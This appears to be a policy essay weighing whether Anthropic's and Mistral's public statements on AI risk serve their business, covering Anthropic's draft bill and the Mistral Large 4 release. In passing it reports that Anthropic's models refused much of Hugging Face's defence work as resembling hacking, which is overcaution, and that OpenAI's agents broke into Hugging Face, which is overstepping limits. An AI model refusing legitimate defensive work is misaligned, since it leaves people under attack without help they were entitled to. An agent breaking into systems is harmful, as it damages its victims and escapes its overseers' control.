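A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress is better evidence of what the company wanted than either essay. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but AI companies could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

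Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thought Anthropic's bill might even make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and wrote that it reads like business interests "winning out" over safety concerns. Some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

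Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to include. Mowshowitz accepted that a company may circulate a draft that falls short of its ideal law, but considered these terms unacceptable even as a compromise.

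Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to limit the government's power to block models. Parekh recounts that in June the US government took the company's best models off the market for twenty days. The draft's high bar for blocking models would have made that harder to repeat.

The draft is strong evidence that Anthropic's business interests affect its lobbying, but it does not fit Mensch's account of those interests very well. He says his competitors want demanding rules that smaller companies cannot meet. Safety advocates complained that the rules Anthropic asked for were too easy on Anthropic, and such rules would be fairly easy on Mistral too. A company can capture a regulator to get either strict or lenient rules, but if Anthropic had wanted only lenient ones, frightening politicians would have been a strange way to get them, since it could have said its models were safe.

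The November essay took tougher positions on blocking models and on state laws than the bill did. Amodei may have preferred those positions all along, or the criticism may have changed his mind. Readers can better judge which is true when Anthropic backs another bill.

### What slowing down cost Anthropic

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time such measures would gain. All the figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid automation.

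| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

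The training delay gains so little because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week would be far less than six weeks.

The estimate of two or three days measures how much time the world gains from the six-week delay. It doesn't show that Anthropic sacrificed little, as someone who believes the motive claim might conclude. Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from its next model, and staff who fix security problems cannot work on new products. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from the repairs. It does show that the delay was a very weak way of slowing AI down, whatever Amodei's reasons for it.

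Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 a week earlier, but they were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but more shareholders would probably have sold if they had expected the delay to do serious damage.

The 14-day wait is harder to defend, since it is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommended for the industry. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. But a sincere company might also refuse to wait longer on its own, for fear of losing the lead to a less careful competitor. Its behavior would differ from an insincere company's only once a law required everyone to wait longer, because it would accept the law while the insincere company looked for a way out.

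Mensch's case gets more support from Amodei's own statement in the September essay that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" than from any of this. Amodei presumably meant to reassure companies that they could slow down together, but the statement is also close to what Lescure accused him of. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI was ahead in 2023, when Amodei saw little sense in a pause.

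Amodei's explanation for his change of mind, that models have become powerful enough to study and dangerous enough to fear, fits those dates equally well. He was also worried about AI safety about five years before Anthropic existed, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), although that paper was about accidents caused by badly designed systems, not extinction. He is therefore unlikely to have invented his concern to sell Claude, though he may now emphasise the remedies that suit Anthropic.

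The warnings also hurt AI leaders politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and officials had come to see them as a "monumental political liability", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic. If the aim was to persuade Washington to write rules against competitors, the campaign had achieved nothing by December. It may have worked better on engineers and on customers who want a careful supplier. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible behaviour.

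### Warnings from people with no company to protect

Any explanation of the warnings as marketing must also account for the people who issue them but gain nothing from Anthropic's sales. Several of them want much stricter measures than Amodei does. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement with China. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, though he wants the driver to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

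Many employees presumably own shares in their companies, so they could profit from a rule that kept those companies in the lead. But VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Stopping would hurt the value of their shares.

Sacks has suggested that the alarm inside the companies was partly staged. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he called the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which drew new attention to AI reform, "orchestrated". Even if he were right about Coxon, the statement by 1,386 employees came out two months before Amodei's call, and Hinton and Bengio had been warning of extinction since 2023.

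These people's sincerity does not clear the executives. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances like the one in favor of closing bars on Sundays, which preachers supported for moral reasons and illegal distillers supported because it brought them customers. The distillers' profits did not make the preachers wrong about drink. Similarly, Anthropic could profit from a fear that it did not create and that may be justified.

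Karpf argues that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough "to stop entrusting him with so much power". He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, so he objects to letting the companies in the race police themselves. Mensch could make the same objection without calling the danger a fiction.

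## Mistral's own interests and its record on AI rules

Mensch says that Altman and Amodei describe AI's dangers in ways that help their companies. The same suspicion applies to him, because Mistral benefits if governments discount the extreme risks and worry instead about dependence on American AI.

### What Mistral stands to gain

A government that regards AI-assisted biological weapons as science fiction has little reason to restrict open weights or require expensive tests from a company trying to catch up. Addressing the danger Mensch prefers to talk about would burden Mistral less. Rules on popular assistants would fall mainly on ChatGPT and its largest competitors, while Mistral describes its business, in *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, as "mission-critical AI for enterprises and governments".

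Fear of dependence helps Mistral more directly. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced its €3 billion funding round in September, presented the company as the supplier for organisations that want powerful AI without giving up control of it. Mistral's valuation had risen by about 75% in the seven months since the New Delhi summit. Many things could explain that rise, presumably including demand for an alternative to American suppliers.

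Some of the money was public. The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the round, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes the fund as the European Commission's. Luxembourg joined as a new investor, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, added to an earlier investment. The French government holds an indirect stake in Mistral, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). Roland Lescure, the finance minister who accused the American companies of self-interest in September, therefore belongs to a government that gains if Mistral does well.

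In November, an interviewer asked Mensch whether Mistral was President Macron's personal project. Mensch said it was not, but he called Macron "very helpful" and compared Macron's support to the American president's promotion of American technology. He also said that Mistral was preparing to sell shares to the public, though not in 2026. Critics pointed out that Anthropic was about to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

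Mistral's ownership is less European than its marketing might suggest. Samsung led its latest funding round, and Nvidia and several American investment firms hold shares. According to The Decoder, Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that American investors owned less than 30% of the company and that he would have preferred European money but could not find enough.

In October, after some European leaders suggested leaving the most advanced models to the United States and China, Mensch published his own warning in an essay called "Build or surrender". He wrote that by withdrawing, Europe would lose "what remains of its place in the world" and be locked into economic dependence without precedent "in the history of civilizations". Days later he said Europe would get "leftovers". Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, reports that Mistral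 planned to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

This looks much like what Mensch calls the marketing of fear. He predicts a historic disaster, and his remedy is to build frontier models in Europe, which is Mistral's business. He does have evidence, since by his figures Europe pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, but this doesn't show that Europe would be better off building its own models. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argues that the gains come from using frontier AI, even though a Commission-backed fund had just invested in a company that builds it.

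### The June 2026 cut in access

In New Delhi, Mensch warned that an American supplier could switch off a European customer's AI. This happened four months later, just after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with more safeguards, when the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access on national security grounds. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks.

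The cut is the strongest evidence for any claim Mensch made at the summit. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" had become the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. He argued that nobody can cut off access to a model whose weights are public, which is true for customers who already have a copy.

Events in July gave Mistral another selling point. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's defenders first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A hospital or bank under attack could have the same problem, and an open model that it runs itself would be useful whatever Mistral's motives for recommending one.

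But open weights remove only part of the dependence. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and the US government can restrict chip exports just as it can order Anthropic to suspend a model. A customer with an old model can keep using it but will eventually need a better one. At a Paris technology conference soon after the cut, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere said sovereignty had to begin with national control of chips, power and data centres. Peter DeSantis of Amazon replied that no country, including the United States, has fully sovereign infrastructure. Nolan (2026) notes in *Europe’s AI wake-up call* that Amazon, the largest cloud provider, would be expected to take that view.

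The cut is also hard to reconcile with Mensch's dismissal of extreme risks. Washington acted because it considered the models dangerous, and Mythos had already found thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Someone can think the order was heavy-handed and still accept that it responded to a real ability. The order also didn't help Anthropic, which lost access to its own customers. It supports Mensch's fear of American power, but not his claim that Amodei warns of danger to protect his business.

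While the EU was negotiating for early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's best cybersecurity models, Mensch advised the French army to keep Mythos away from its code. A foreign company that has mapped the weaknesses in an army's software knows something dangerous. But the advice also serves Mistral's interests, because it would keep a competitor out of a market where Mistral sells.

### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

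In 2023, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to place obligations on the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mistral asked the EU to regulate applications instead. Mensch argued mainly that such models are like a programming language, but also that rules on applications would make developers compete to supply safe models and filters. Mistral had good access to the French government. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder.

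In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December, negotiators nonetheless agreed on documentation and copyright duties for these models, with heavier duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Mistral still gained a good deal from the compromise, because the law exempts open-source models from most of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

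The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4 among the models above that threshold. Mistral's open models of 2023 were far below it, so the strictest rules initially applied to its American competitors. Mistral lobbied over the law, and the threshold burdens other companies more than it burdens Mistral, which is the reverse of the pattern Mensch complains about.

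Mistral has probably lost that advantage. Assuming each of the 3,800 chips used for Large 4 performed about 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would have done 3.8 × 10^18 a second and passed 10^25 operations in about a month. Training a model of that size usually takes longer.

In February 2024, less than three months after the compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not publish at the time. Microsoft also made a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had heard arguments for protecting an independent European company that published its models. A start-up needs distribution and revenue. Mistral kept releasing other models openly, but the episode shows that its commitment to open weights can give way to business needs.

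### The request for a delay and the code of practice

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mensch, published a letter asking the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would cover the duties for general-purpose models, due to apply a month later, and those for high-risk uses of AI. They said unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete. They had a point about the timing, because the Commission had still not published the code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could comply.

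The Commission refused the next day, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, so the campaign for a delay had some effect.

The code came out on 10 July, a week after the letter, and Mistral signed it at once. The code is voluntary, but the duties it explains are law. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission could enforce them for new models from August 2026, a year after they took effect, and for existing models from August 2027. Mistral released Large 4 two months after the date for new models.

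The code's safety chapter requires developers of systemic-risk models to identify, assess, reduce and report the dangers throughout a model's life, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. These dangers include biological weapons and loss of human control. Mistral thus agreed to manage risks that its chief executive called science fiction seven months later.

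Mistral could honestly ask for a delay and then comply when the answer was no. Signing the EU's code also counts against the claim that Mistral resists every safety rule, particularly since Meta refused to sign. But it is only modest evidence that Mistral is concerned about the risks. Signatories could expect an easier relationship with the regulator, and a company that sells itself as the trustworthy European choice could hardly stay out of it.

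### The model that answered dangerous requests

Mistral released its first model, the small Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Users soon found that it would give detailed bomb-making instructions, which ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused to provide. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that could answer anything and then tell it what to refuse. In his view, the company that turns the model into a product should be responsible for that second step, and Mistral should supply the tools.

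This division of labour makes sense for honest customers. A police force may need a model that can discuss explosives, whereas a children's tutoring company needs one that won't, and neither benefits if Mistral decides for both. But it doesn't stop a customer who wants to build a bomb, because that customer is also the application maker and will leave the filters out.

The harm from Mistral 7B was probably small, because the model was weak and bomb instructions were already easy to find. The policy becomes harder to defend as models get better, because its safety depended on the model giving criminals little information they could not look up.

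Mistral takes a similar position on military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral builds defence applications around European sovereignty but disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy them. It is odd that Mensch assigns the developer so little responsibility, because he had said in New Delhi that the people who own AI are to blame for its dangers.

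### The missing safety framework and outside ratings

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral and other AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company would state which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Mistral still had no public framework on 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index.

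The EU code also requires a safety framework, but signatories can send it to the Commission without publishing all of it. Mistral may therefore have had a framework that outsiders could not read, which would satisfy the code but not the promise the company made in Seoul.

Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the index, using 37 indicators. Mistral came last, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 4 is an A. It failed five of the six categories and got a D- in the other, information sharing. The reviewers wrote that its leadership "consistently downplays — and at times dismisses — frontier risk".

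Mensch could object to the judges and their criteria. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 call for a pause, and one of the seven experts, David Krueger, initiated the extinction statement published that year. One category covers existential safety, and companies also gain credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence. Mistral arguably lost marks partly because Mensch disagrees with the people who designed the assessment. Unlike five other companies, Mistral also did not complete the institute's survey, so the experts had less information about it.

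That objection does not explain the F for current harms. This category covers common concerns about present-day AI, such as harmful answers, users' privacy and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. The reviewers said Mistral and DeepSeek performed significantly worse than the other companies on the safety benchmarks.

The companies that warn about extreme risks did not do well either. Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. This helps Mensch's case more than anything in the speeches from New Delhi, because a company that loosens its own limits while saying the danger is growing invites the suspicion that it does not believe what it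 says. Some of the companies reply that stopping alone would achieve little if their competitors carried on.

Mistral did better in a second outside rating. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates an older model "Very Good" for safety in French. The tested system included a separate filter that checks the model's answers. The result therefore supports Mensch's view that a company can make a permissive model safe when it builds a product, but someone who downloads only the model does not get the filter.

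Another test concerned AI's influence on what people think, which Mensch says is the real danger. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 AI systems 75 questions based on Russian propaganda. All four Mistral models scored under 40% for resisting it, and the best of them ranked 47th, according to Miller (2026), in *Mistral AI Faces Challenges in Propaganda Resistance Ratings*. The test is small, and repeating a false story when asked about it is much less serious than steering voters towards a candidate. But if Mensch is right about the danger, one would expect this result to worry Mistral most.

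### Tests before the release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral handled Large 4 more cautiously than Mistral 7B. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview to customers, available only through its own service, and it published the weights on 29 October. Mistral says that between those dates, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities looked for problems in a version with fewer restrictions and greater hacking abilities. This is a sensible way to test an open model, because criminals can remove the restrictions too.

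The schedule weakens the test in two ways. Mistral announced on the first day that the weights would come out by the end of the month, before it could know what the testers would find. It also kept training the model during those three weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well AI agents write software and run commands, rose from 28% to 41%, so anyone who examined only the first version saw a noticeably weaker model than the later one.

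Outsiders also know little about who the testers were. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, notes that Mistral described the early users only as governments and enterprises. Mistral's release announcement included praise from security companies for the model's usefulness, but these companies are prospective customers, and their praise is a poor substitute for an independent report on what the model could help an attacker do.

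Mistral also reported that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests from three existing sets of test questions, the highest rate it had measured among open models. The model still complied with about one in 29, and the figure applies only if nobody has trained the refusals away. A compressed version of Large 4 runs on four Nvidia chips, so a criminal group could run it without a data centre and might not need much money to do that training.

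A better defence of the release is that attackers already had similar tools. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese open models ahead of it on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, at 57% and 56% against 51%. The index measures how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws. The release therefore probably added little to what a determined attacker could do, while defenders gained a model they could run themselves from a supplier that many European companies would trust more than a Chinese one.

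LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that independent results supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but also showed weaknesses in programming. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, planned to test the model in depth after the weights were public.

Mensch says Mistral's models can find the same weaknesses as Mythos. If that is true, publishing such models gives attackers an ability that Anthropic at first restricted to selected defenders. If he is exaggerating, an army that follows his advice and refuses Mythos may leave weaknesses for an enemy to find. He could answer that defenders will benefit more than attackers. DeSantis of Amazon expects that in the long term, but he told Nolan he was concerned about the short term, while security teams are still learning to deal with the new attacks.

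### What an interest does and does not prove

Mistral's interests are as obvious as those of the companies Mensch criticises. They affect how much readers should trust his word, but not whether he is right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 30% chance a particular danger is real, and then hears an expert say that it is. If the expert would say so 90% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to about 66%. Now suppose the expert sells the remedy and would give the warning 80% of the time even if there were no danger. The chance then rises only to about 33%. Learning about the expert's interest cancels most of the increase, but lowering the estimate below 30% would take evidence about the danger itself.

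The same reasoning applies when a businessman calls a danger science fiction. Mensch would have had commercial reasons to say so in February whether or not it was true, so people can learn very little from his saying it. His warning about American suppliers deserved the same caution when he gave it. It became more credible because of the cut in June, not because of anything about his motives.

Statements that hurt the speaker's business deserve more weight, because the speaker would be less likely to make them if they were false. For example, Amodei has included AI companies among the actors who might abuse AI, and Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from its own models. Mensch has made fewer such statements. Even when he warned in September that agents can behave unexpectedly, he mentioned the monitoring systems Mistral sells.

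Mensch's charge in New Delhi rested largely on the interests of the people he was criticizing. His critics could use the same reasoning to call his dismissal of extreme risks a sales pitch, since he sells open weights. Anyone who accepts the first argument has to accept the second, and would then be dismissing both sides' testimony without learning anything about how dangerous AI is.
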